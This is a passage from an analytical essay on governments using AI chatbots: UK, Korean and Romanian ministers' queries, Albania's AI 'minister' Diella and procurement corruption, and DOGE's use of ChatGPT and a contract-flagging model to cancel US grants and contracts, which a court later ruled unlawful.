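Only the question about slow adoption has much to do with policy. The answer listed ten causes, including cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support. It then listed remedies that Kyle hadn't asked for, such as grants, training programmes and awareness campaigns. A minister who asks a chatbot for an explanation may therefore also come away with a policy agenda, though this doesn't mean that Kyle took any notice of the one he was given.

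The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quotes the government's response that Kyle's use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he got from officials. The headline's phrase "policy advice" seems to overstate what he asked for in seven questions about podcasts, definitions and small businesses.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, argues that a technology secretary who did not explore these tools would be neglecting his duty, but he thinks Kyle's question about small businesses was a bad one. At best, he would expect the answer to be roughly the average of what people had published before September 2023, when the training data ended for the model he assumes Kyle used. That is a poor guide to how businesses were using AI in 2025. Willison would instead have asked for possible reasons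 to investigate, or for the names of people and departments who might know. He considers definitions of established terms a much safer use, and two physicists whom *New Scientist* consulted were pleasantly surprised by the answer Kyle got about quantum.

The information view easily explains all of this. Kyle did not publish the answers or cite them as reasons for anything, so they could not have coordinated people or justified a decision. Nor was he preparing a scapegoat. In the PoliticsHome interview, he promised to answer to the public himself if the government's AI tools went wrong, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a minister who wanted to blame them. However, the promise was easy to make before anything had gone wrong, and it concerned public services, not his own questions to the chatbot.

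Romania's digitalization minister, Bogdan Dumitru, who has a doctorate in AI, has described using it more ambitiously. According to Mediafax's *Ministrul Digitalizării are consilieri virtuali*, he runs several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has them search Romanian laws for flaws and provisions he could strengthen. AI also helped him decipher the acronyms in public administration. He doesn't let the agents publish anything or act in his name. This is also a search for information, but it could have more influence than Kyle's questions, because if an agent finds a flaw in one law and misses it in another, that affects which law the minister considers changing.

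### President Lee publishes an answer

South Korea had just created two agencies to replace its prosecutors' office, and President Lee Jae Myung wanted their chiefs to attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that one of the agencies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, might have to investigate the president or his government. Its chief first attended on 20 October 2026. The next day Lee replied to his critics in a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", which reproduced answers from Google's chatbot. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) summarizes the chatbot's argument that barring the two chiefs from the Cabinet would contradict the Government Organization Act, which puts their agencies under the president's authority.

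Lee had been calling for investigative chiefs to attend since January, so the idea can't have come from this answer. He was using it to legitimate a decision he had already made. His office said that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI system how to govern. That may be true, because he may consult chatbots routinely. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* recalls that before taking office he had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research. But if he had only wanted to check the Act, he could have quoted it directly. Quoting Gemini added the apparent support of something outside the dispute, which is what Boyer means by ostensive detachment.

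Lee's appeal to Gemini didn't persuade the opposition, whose members asked it themselves. Kim Jae-won asked whether the chiefs' attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and reported a warning that it could make them look less independent. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Na Kyung-won shared another unfavourable answer and accused Lee of framing his question to get the reply he wanted, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). am730's *李在明為施政辯護「問過Gemini」* reports that other critics suggested letting AI be president, since it would do better in every respect.

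The answers may be compatible. A law can put an agency under the president while having its head in the Cabinet still damages public confidence in it. Lee asked about the law and Kim asked about confidence, and each got an answer that suited him. When neighbours' oracles clashed, the Azande could turn to the chief's oracle, but no version of Gemini has that status. Gemini could not coordinate the politicians, because each could get his own answer from it.

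Lee also lacked the advantage of a Shang king, whose authority may have come from being the person who could ask questions through divination. ChatGPT alone has over a billion users, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), so being able to consult a chatbot doesn't set a president apart from his critics.

A published answer is also weak evidence because nobody sees the attempts before it. A leader can keep asking until he gets a favourable answer, much as a Greek general could repeat a sacrifice, but Xenophon's soldiers at least saw the failed sacrifices. There is no evidence that Lee did this, but sceptical readers can't rule it out. He could come closest to Xenophon's openness by publishing his whole conversation. Even then, others might not get the same result, since chatbots can answer identical questions differently, as the researchers Danaé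 Metaxa and Alex Engler have pointed out.

The leaders' offices in Sweden, Britain and South Korea all played down the chatbot's role, whereas a leader who wanted to shift blame would stress how much he had relied on it. This is evidence against blame-shifting in these cases, but it is weak because none of the leaders was defending a decision that had ended in disaster.

### What the records leave out

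The seven released questions are almost certainly not all of Kyle's conversations about his work. He told PoliticsHome that he often asked about the people and organizations behind an innovation, but none of the seven questions is about them. The department may have classed those conversations as private, or he may have exaggerated. The released text also has no dates, so nobody can compare a question with what Kyle said or decided before and after it. Willison points out that the logs can't show how much Kyle depended on the answers. He might have asked out of curiosity and then talked to experts, or he might have based policy on what he read.

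To measure a chatbot's influence on a leader, we would need to know what the leader intended before asking it and what officials had advised. Otherwise we can't distinguish a leader who followed the chatbot's suggestion from one who had already made up his mind.

Other British ministers have disclosed even less. On 10 April 2025, DSIT (2025) told one requester that the department's other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Another requester had asked for four of those ministers' official exchanges with ChatGPT "and other generative AI systems". In a reply published the same day, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held such information but refused to release it. Both replies could be accurate if the ministers had used a product other than ChatGPT. The following month, the department refused a request for chatbot records from ministers across the government (DSIT, *Records of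 interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025).

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office in September 2025, according to the freedom-of-information reply that Tech.eu describes. But both use them privately, and Narayan reportedly does so for "core research" and background information. Ministers may well use at work what they learn from a chatbot at home. Kyle's experience also gave later ministers a good reason to keep chatbots out of official business, or at least to regard their questions as personal, though there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour.

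Official rules mostly concern security and record-keeping. According to Realitatea's *Țara UE care le interzice angajaților de la stat să mai folosească* (2026), the Swedish Government Offices, which include the prime minister's office, blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers from 26 October 2026. Staff might otherwise have entered confidential information without a contract to protect it. Employees can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform, so a Swedish minister can still consult a language model. Mediafax's *Securitatea datelor* reports that the European Parliament went further in February by turning off AI functions on its work devices.

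In Britain, when staff at public bodies use AI for work, both their prompts and the answers are subject to disclosure, according to the information regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. It advises public bodies to move official material out of the chatbot and into their own filing systems. But the right to disclosure covers only records that somebody has kept. Thousands of civil servants have used Redbox, a chatbot built for the civil service, and Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) reports that departments say they keep no record of what users typed into it.

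## Albania's virtual minister: an AI system presented as impartial

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister in charge of public procurement, the purchase of goods, services and building work with public money. Rama claimed it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). By November 2026 there was no public evidence that Diella had decided a tender, and prosecutors had accused the heads of the agency that built it of rigging tenders.

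### What Rama appointed

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for online services. The National Agency for Information Society, or AKSHI, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. OpenAI's language models generate the replies, and AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide them. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, which the portal's existing software produced.

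The title of minister has little legal substance. Diella was not on the cabinet list that President Bajram Begaj approved. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. The decree leaves it unclear who would answer for a particular contract award, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

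On 18 September 2025, Rama played a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, an animated woman in traditional dress, to parliament. The script had the avatar say it had no personal ambitions or interests, promise decisions free of favouritism and corruption, and say it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

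Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. If he is right, Rama benefited even though his opponents didn't believe in Diella. The legitimacy that the Yongzheng Emperor sought, by contrast, depended on an audience that took the sign seriously.

Romania's government had put on a similar show in 2023 with Ion, which it called the first AI councillor. Kayser-Bril writes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion later turned out to be staged, and that Ion's website had stopped working by early 2025. Diella at least had a working chatbot behind it, but that chatbot answered questions about government forms, which is very different from judging bids.

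### Promises and deadlines

According to Tirfax News, Rama said in a 2025 speech that AI would run 95% of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026. In a March 2026 speech, reported in NOA's *Rama* (2026), he said the reform would be finished in 2027. Two months later, he said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that construction could begin. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* quotes him as saying that ministries no longer ran tenders because a central purchasing body had taken them over.

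El País reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network looked into Diella's role in September 2026 and found it still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development.

24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes how the government presented a new model of centralized procurement in November 2026, with a video message from the avatar. Under the plans, AI would analyse risk and prepare documents. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Diella will also manage a virtual file for each business, so that firms don't have to collect the same papers for every bid. Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for "a range of procurement processes", but he didn't say which ones.

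These could be useful clerical jobs, but they are much less than the role announced in September 2025, when Diella was supposed to make every tender "100 percent free from corruption". Diella has no published record of deciding tenders, so nobody can yet say whether it does so without corruption. We can still ask what would change if an AI system did.

### Where people decide in a tender

A public tender has roughly five steps. The table shows how software and people might divide the work if the government eventually let software score the bids.

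| Step | What software could do | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Draft the documents | What to buy, the maximum price, the requirements and how much each one counts |
| Eligibility | Check certificates and tax records | Which missing papers exclude a firm, and who gets an exception |
| Scoring | Apply a formula or rate written proposals | The formula, or the model and its instructions |
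| Award | Rank the bids | Whether to sign, cancel or start again |
| Appeal | Retrieve the records | Whether a complaint is justified and what follows |

The first step can settle the result. Suppose firm A scores 90 out of 100 for price and 60 for quality, while firm B scores 60 for price and 90 for quality. If price counts for 55% of the total, A wins by 76.5 to 73.5. If it counts for 45%, B wins by the same margin. An official who knows roughly how the firms compare can therefore choose the winner by setting the weights before either firm bids, and the software will still score both correctly. A rule that bidders must have completed three similar state contracts could exclude A altogether.

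An impartial machine can make a biased decision more believable. At the scoring step, there would be real ostensive detachment, Boyer's term for the visible separation of a verdict from anyone's interests. People who see that no official touched the scores may be less inclined to ask who chose the weights. A Shang king had similar control because he chose which questions to put to his ancestors, but everyone knew that he asked the questions and interpreted the answers. In Albania, the avatar is much more visible than the officials who write the criteria.

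### The investigation of AKSHI

The allegations against AKSHI show how much of a fraud can take place outside the scoring of bids. Prosecutors have examined 19 of its tenders, worth up to about €59 million. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), they allege that a criminal group and senior officials fixed the winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders, and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur who had appealed against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders was kidnapped to make him withdraw the appeals, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarizes findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

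An incorruptible scorer might have made it harder to rig the choice of winners, if the criteria were fair. It couldn't have corrected an inflated budget, because every bid it compared would have been too high. It also couldn't have protected a man who was afraid to appeal.

Prosecutors announced in December 2025 that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were under house arrest. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case, the businessman Ergys Agasi, in August 2026. By then nobody had been tried, and IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had brought charges but no indictments. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of the order.

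Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reports no sign that anyone used the system for fraud, so the investigation doesn't show that Diella is corrupt. But it does undermine the argument that a tender is safe because a machine has no relatives to favour and no use for money. AKSHI's staff can change the machine, and they could be swayed by family or money.

Kayser-Bril thinks that a system nobody can audit would make collusion safer. Officials and bidders who arrange a kickback now risk somebody noticing a strange decision. If they could alter the code or plant misleading examples in the training data, they could favour a bidder "without leaving a trace". That seems too strong, because software teams normally keep a record of every change. But AKSHI would keep the record for its own system, so an outside auditor would need a copy that AKSHI couldn't edit.

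### What a rule-bound system could improve

Albania also has reason to expect automation to reduce corruption. Rama has called it "a country of cousins", where completely fair dealings are difficult. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) credits e-Albania with putting 95% of services online, and Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* reports that applying online ended an old system of bribing officials to issue documents quickly. No official handles the application, so nobody can ask for a bribe.

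Parts of a tender take almost no judgement, much like issuing a birth certificate. If software takes a firm's tax record straight from the tax office, an official can't lose the certificate of a company he dislikes. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, thinks Diella is worth exploring if it could help reduce corruption, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. The article adds that standardized procedures leave less room for patronage. But deciding which of two road designs is better takes a lot of judgement, and that is where an official can most easily favour a friend without breaking a rule.

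The best part of the November plan is the promise of manual checks. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that, contrary to the original idea, the process will not be "closed off on Diella's screen". He expects losing bidders to want to check every page at first, and hopes they will later believe that the winners deserved to win. Xenophon similarly invited suspicious soldiers to watch his sacrifices, but most of them didn't know how to interpret the animals' livers.

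A losing bidder can check a score from a published formula with a calculator. If a language model rated the written proposals, the firm would need the exact model, its instructions and all the documents, and a second run might still give a different rating. In the example above, where price counts for 55%, B would win if the model gave its proposal 97 for quality instead of 90. If ratings varied that much from run to run, the result would depend partly on chance, and anyone who could run the model several times and keep one result could influence who won.

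It therefore seems sensible to let software apply rules to things that people can count or look up, and to have named officials sign the remaining judgements. Rama's minister would be less impressive, but others could check the system.

### Accepting the procedure and accepting the result

Experiments on decisions similar to awarding contracts suggest that people object less to AI systems when humans stay involved. In 2020 the communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an online experiment in which 572 participants judged one of three ways of making decisions in the European Union: by politicians alone, by AI systems alone, or by both together. Participants considered the existing arrangement, politicians alone, the most open to citizens. The experiment found no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in how participants rated the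 quality of the process and its results. Participants tended to regard decisions by AI systems alone as illegitimate.

On this evidence, the November 2026 plan, in which AI prepares documents and people can check them, should be easier to accept than the minister Rama first described. But the participants were judging a hypothetical arrangement, and bidders who had just lost a contract might react differently.

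Losing seems to have a large effect on how fair people think a system is. In another experiment from 2020, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu asked online workers to rate the fairness of an algorithm that decided whether they earned a special qualification. Workers rated it as fairer if it decided in their favour, and this had a larger effect than telling them that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. The setting was a commercial website, not a government, but a firm bidding for a road contract has at least as much reason to like a system that picks it.

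A survey that asks the public whether AI tenders sound fair therefore doesn't measure whether bidders accept the results. Albanian tenders attract 3.7 bidders on average, according to figures that Rama presented in May 2026, so about 73% of bids lose. If a procedure has any legitimacy of its own, it should make losing bidders more willing to accept the result. Researchers could test this by describing the same award to firms or citizens, randomly varying whether officials, software or both had made it, and separately varying whether the result was good for them. If people approved only when the result was good for them, whoever had decided, the software would have added no legitimacy.

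Trust in officials should affect whether people welcome an AI minister, because they compare it with whoever would otherwise decide. Someone who expects the software to get a quarter of tenders wrong should welcome it if she thinks officials rig half of them, but not if she thinks they rig one in ten. This suggests that an AI minister would be most popular where people trust the government least.

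But if the first person also believes that the same officials control the software, she will expect it to rig half of the tenders too. Distrust of officials makes people more willing to trust the machine only as far as they think it is independent of those officials, and the charges against AKSHI's leaders give Albanians good reason to doubt that it is. Rama may also have had foreign officials in mind, who may know less than Albanian bidders about who runs the system. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has to show progress against corruption to do so.

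### What evidence from tenders would show

Rama's figures from May 2026 are a baseline, because AI was not yet choosing the winners of tenders. Telegrafi's *Rama* reports that 23.3% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with an average of 32.3% in the European Union, and that tenders averaged 3.7 bidders in Albania and 3.2 in the Union. A single bidder is a common warning sign of a rigged tender, so Albania was already doing better than the Union by this measure. But EU officials reported in November 2025 that corruption remained widespread in vulnerable sectors, according to Antena 3.

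Both can be true, because anyone who rigs a tender can have friendly firms submit bids meant to lose, which raises the number of bidders without adding competition. So a fall in single-bid contracts after the government introduced AI would, on its own, be weak evidence that competition had increased.

Prices are harder to fake if an independent expert estimates in advance what the work should cost. It would also help to know how often firms without previous state contracts win, and how much costs rise after signing, since a company can bid low and recover the money later through changes to the contract. Tirana Times reported that companies that won AKSHI's tenders had unusually high profit margins, which is another clue, but software firms often have high margins on honest work too. Comparing these margins with the same firms' margins on private contracts would be more informative.

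A fall in appeals after the reform could mean that losing bidders had come to trust the process, as Rama could claim, or that somebody had threatened them. The share of appeals that an independent body upholds would be better evidence, along with anonymous interviews with firms that decided not to complain.

The strongest test would randomly assign comparable tenders to the new system or the existing procedure, with the same people writing the criteria for both. The government would need roughly 900 tenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in single-bid contracts from 23.3% to 18%. Detecting a change in prices might take fewer tenders, depending on how much prices vary.

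As a cheaper first test, independent auditors could run the finished system on old tenders, including the 19 that prosecutors examined, without giving it the winners' names. Some of these tenders are state secrets, so the auditors would need clearance. If the system chose other firms, it might have stopped some of the alleged fraud. If it chose the same ones, the problem probably lay in the criteria or in who had dared to bid, which more honest scoring would not have fixed.

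## Language-model output as grounds for cutting US grants and contracts

Before Rama promised that an AI system would award public contracts, US officials had already used language models to help cancel grants and contracts. President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending. One DOGE employee asked ChatGPT about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in fields such as history and literature. Another used a language model to review contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans.

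Officials might have used the models to choose what to cancel, or only to justify cuts they had already decided on. To tell which, we need cases where the model's answer went against what officials wanted, just as the best test of the Naskapi bone would be the days when it pointed away from the hunters' plan. If the model's answer led officials to spare a grant they had meant to cancel, it influenced the decision. If they cancelled the grant anyway, the answer at most helped to legitimize the cut.

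### From executive order to termination letter

The evidence on the humanities grants is unusually good, because scholarly associations and writers sued and DOGE staff had to testify under oath. Much of it appears in federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), broadly the effort to include groups that institutions have tended to exclude. In response, NEH staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI and related subjects.

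Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden administration. About $322 million of the grant money was left, and Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw it back. McDonald later testified that the objective was "a clean slate".

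Fox turned to ChatGPT after this meeting. Nobody had told him to use a language model, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent letters ending more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the NEH, could remember only "a couple" of earlier terminations.

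### One question, 1,162 times

Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT with the same prompt, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. The prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT received only the short description of each grant in the NEH's spreadsheet, and Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications either.

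The words "at all" in the prompt meant that even a slight connection was enough for a "Yes". A project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses got a "Yes" because it would give insight into Jewish thought. A history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes also got a "Yes", with a reason that only summarized the project. That answer was nearly 180 characters long and contained "this description", so either the model did not follow its instructions or Fox also used another version of the prompt. ChatGPT flagged a plan to digitize old medical books with paper flaps on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fortune (2026) reports that one museum lost a $350,000 grant to replace its heating, ventilation and air conditioning.

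McMahon accepts that some of the answers did pick out subjects commonly associated with DEI. She also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to say "Yes". Nobody seems to have tested this, and the low bar alone may explain many of the answers.

Fox used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI, even those they had rated "low". This procedure made a grant more likely to end up on the list, just as a Greek general who sacrificed again only after bad signs became more likely to get permission to march. A second review reduces errors only if it can also remove grants from the list. If a flag from either the staff or the model is enough, and each wrongly flags one harmless grant in five, independently of the other, 36% of harmless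 grants end up flagged.

### Grants that ChatGPT cleared

After seeing the finished list, with its column headed "DEI Rationale", McDonald emailed Fox on 1 April to argue that DOGE should let a project continue wherever the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald later testified that he had been worried about rationales that failed to justify a cancellation, so we can't tell from the email how many of the grants he wanted to save had a plain "No".

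The totals suggest that a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants* reports that ChatGPT labelled 1,057 of 1,163 proposals as DEI. That count comes from a news-summary site and may be wrong. If it is roughly right, ChatGPT cleared about 106 grants, and DOGE cancelled about 60% of those even if all 40 survivors were among them.

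People also seem to have chosen which grants to keep. The list consisted largely of archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. The ACLS attributes it to McDonald and Wolfson, although McDonald couldn't explain in his deposition why some of the grants on it had been kept.

ChatGPT may still have made a difference to grants that staff had rated "not applicable". Without it, Fox would have had to write his own reasons for cancelling them, and he might have given up on some. But Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they also wanted to end grants that were unrelated to DEI but didn't fit the new administration's priorities. DOGE therefore seems to have largely settled the outcome when it targeted Biden-era grants, before Fox wrote his prompt. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*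 describes ChatGPT as helping to "come up with rationales", which seems about right.

This was an odd way to legitimate the cuts, because DOGE hid where the reasons came from. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and he testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job. The termination letter that McMahon quotes mentions neither ChatGPT nor DEI, and instead cites grounds including the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and the grantee's alleged failure to comply with the terms of the grant. A diviner's verdict carries weight because people know that it came from a diviner, but ChatGPT's answers could not gain authority this way because their source was hidden. At most, they made it look as if somebody had considered each grant. They also helped McDonald object, because he could point to the answers that made no sense.

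### The veterans' contracts

The evidence about the VA comes mainly from journalists rather than sworn testimony, so conclusions are less certain. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, interviewed Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, and asked experts to examine his code and prompts. His program labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them.

Trump's order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia told ProPublica, in a report republished by Truthout, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. He finished the first version of his program on his second day in the job, using AI to write some of the code.

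Lavingia's prompt was much longer than Fox's. According to Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, Lavingia asked the model who each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited, and told it to spare computer systems "directly supporting patient care". But Lavingia didn't tell the model how the department worked or which contracts the law required, and the model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The model labelled part of the department's own purchasing system "munchable". It also flagged a contract for internet service, which hospitals plainly need even though it isn't itself patient care, according to beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*.

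The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, some of which were worth only thousands of dollars. An attentive reviewer should have noticed the same figure appearing 1,100 times. Lavingia said that VA employees reviewed his list and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". But many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

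| Step | Humanities grants | Veterans' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | End DEI grants and, in practice, nearly all Biden-era grants | End contracts that did not directly support patient care |
| Items to review | 1,162 descriptions submitted to ChatGPT | About 90,000 contracts |
| Text the model received | Short description | About the first 2,500 words |
| Review | Fox and Cavanaugh, who overruled the acting chairman | VA employees, according to Lavingia |
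| Cuts | More than 1,400 grants | Hundreds of contracts |

The model probably had more influence at the VA than at the NEH. DOGE wanted to end nearly all of the humanities grants, so it hardly needed to choose among them, but the VA needed most of its contracts to keep its hospitals running, so the cuts there had to be selective.

Lavingia said he put the "munchable" contracts at the top of his list. Reviewers could remove wrongly flagged contracts, but with a month to review 90,000 contracts, they were unlikely to look far down the list. The model could therefore affect which contracts the department cancelled even if people reviewed every cancellation. To measure this effect, we would need to compare how often reviewers cancelled flagged contracts and similar unflagged ones.

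Lavingia didn't claim his program was reliable. Emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* quotes him as saying he would never recommend that someone "run my code and do what it says".

### Whether the staff had time to read

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, praised DOGE's work on vetting contracts. Lavingia defended his program by saying there were too many contracts and too little time. At ten minutes each, 90,000 contracts would take a person 15,000 hours to review, or about 85 people working full time for a month. A large department could perhaps have found 85 people who understood its contracts, but not easily at such short notice. It was therefore reasonable to use software for a first sort, but not to rely on a model that outputs made-up prices.

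The same defence is much weaker for the humanities grants. Fox and Cavanaugh could have split the 1,162 descriptions and, at five minutes per description, read them all in about six working days. Nearly three weeks passed between their first meeting at the NEH and the first letters. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally acted quickly to keep government employees from "dragging their feet" over cancellations. That explains why DOGE hurried, but it gives no reason to think ChatGPT's answers were good enough.

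### Blaming ChatGPT in court

The government did not mention ChatGPT when it first had to explain the humanities cuts. It gave the court 27 documents, none of which described how the grants were selected, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Once ChatGPT's role was public, government lawyers played it down. According to the part of the ruling reproduced on SDNY Blog, they argued that Fox had used the model only to bring out the context of the grants and to inform the "DEI rationale". They also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had, not the government.

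These arguments are not very consistent with each other. If ChatGPT only helped Fox to describe grants, then Fox and Cavanaugh made the classification that mattered. McMahon compared the government's excuse to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". In the experiments on blame, people who let a die decide got some protection from blame, but the government got none from using ChatGPT in this court.

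On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cuts violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the government must rescind its letters but does not have to pay the grantees immediately. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the government would appeal.

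The government might well have lost even if Fox had never used ChatGPT. In 2025, before the details about ChatGPT came out, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on their free speech claim and temporarily blocked the cuts. She had not yet found them likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but that changed when emails and testimony showed who had really made the decisions.

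The plaintiffs also added the equal protection claim during the case, partly because of Fox's keyword searches and use of ChatGPT. His prompt gave them useful evidence because it put his criterion in writing. He also left a spreadsheet with more than a thousand answers to the same question, while an official who skimmed a description and disliked it might have left no record of why. Using a chatbot therefore probably increased the government's legal risk.

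It also made the officials more vulnerable to public criticism. Videos of the depositions spread widely online, and viewers ridiculed Fox and Cavanaugh for failing to explain their decisions. The government warned that Fox in particular faced harassment and death threats, and asked McMahon to order the videos taken down, according to NextShark's *DOGE’s ChatGPT-driven grant cuts put Asian American history at risk*. She allowed them online, according to the plaintiffs' press release of 23 March, *Ruling Allows Online Publication of Deposition Videos in NEH Funding Case* (2026). Lavingia's program also drew attention from Congress. ProPublica reported that senators called for a federal watchdog to investigate the VA's cancellations and complained that the administration was stonewalling them.

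DOGE had first tried to put the responsibility for the humanities cuts on a person. Its staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and told grantees to email him with urgent questions. In court, the government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he claimed this himself. But on 1 April he had written to Fox, "it's your decision". NEH officials also told grantees that DOGE was responsible, and one added that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

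## Who steers when the adviser has tendencies of its own

In the humanities case, Justin Fox's influence on the answers was fairly easy to see, because he had put the words "at all" in his prompt. But ChatGPT would have leaned one way or another on some of the grants however he had worded it. Unlike a fair coin, a human diviner can favour his own aims or his client's, and Xenophon accused Silanus of favouring his own. A language model's tendencies come from its training, from instructions that its operator (the company or office that set it up) adds to every conversation, and from the user's wording.

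An adviser steers a decision if a different aim or tendency would have led to a different choice. It can therefore steer people through a tendency alone, without having an aim. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high may lead people to diet.

### Who controls each step

Even when a fair random device gives the answer, somebody still chooses the question. An Azande accuser had little influence over which fowl died, but he chose whose name to put to the oracle. The table compares who usually controls each step.

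| Step | Coin | Human diviner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The person who tosses it | The client, sometimes with the diviner's help | The user, plus the operator's hidden instructions |
| Listing the options | The person who tosses it | The client or the diviner | The user or, often, the model |
| Reading the answer | Nobody needs to | The diviner, the king or the group | The user, with less room because the answer is in plain words |
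| Asking again | Easy, but visible if the toss is public | Costs a fee or an animal | Nearly free and usually private |
| Refusing to answer | Impossible | The diviner | The company, through training and rules |

The biggest change is probably who lists the options. Greek generals normally used a sacrifice to ask about a plan they already had, and the answer could only be yes or no. When Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, the reply also listed remedies. A leader can't choose an option he has never heard of, so leaving one off the list steers him even if everything on it is accurate.

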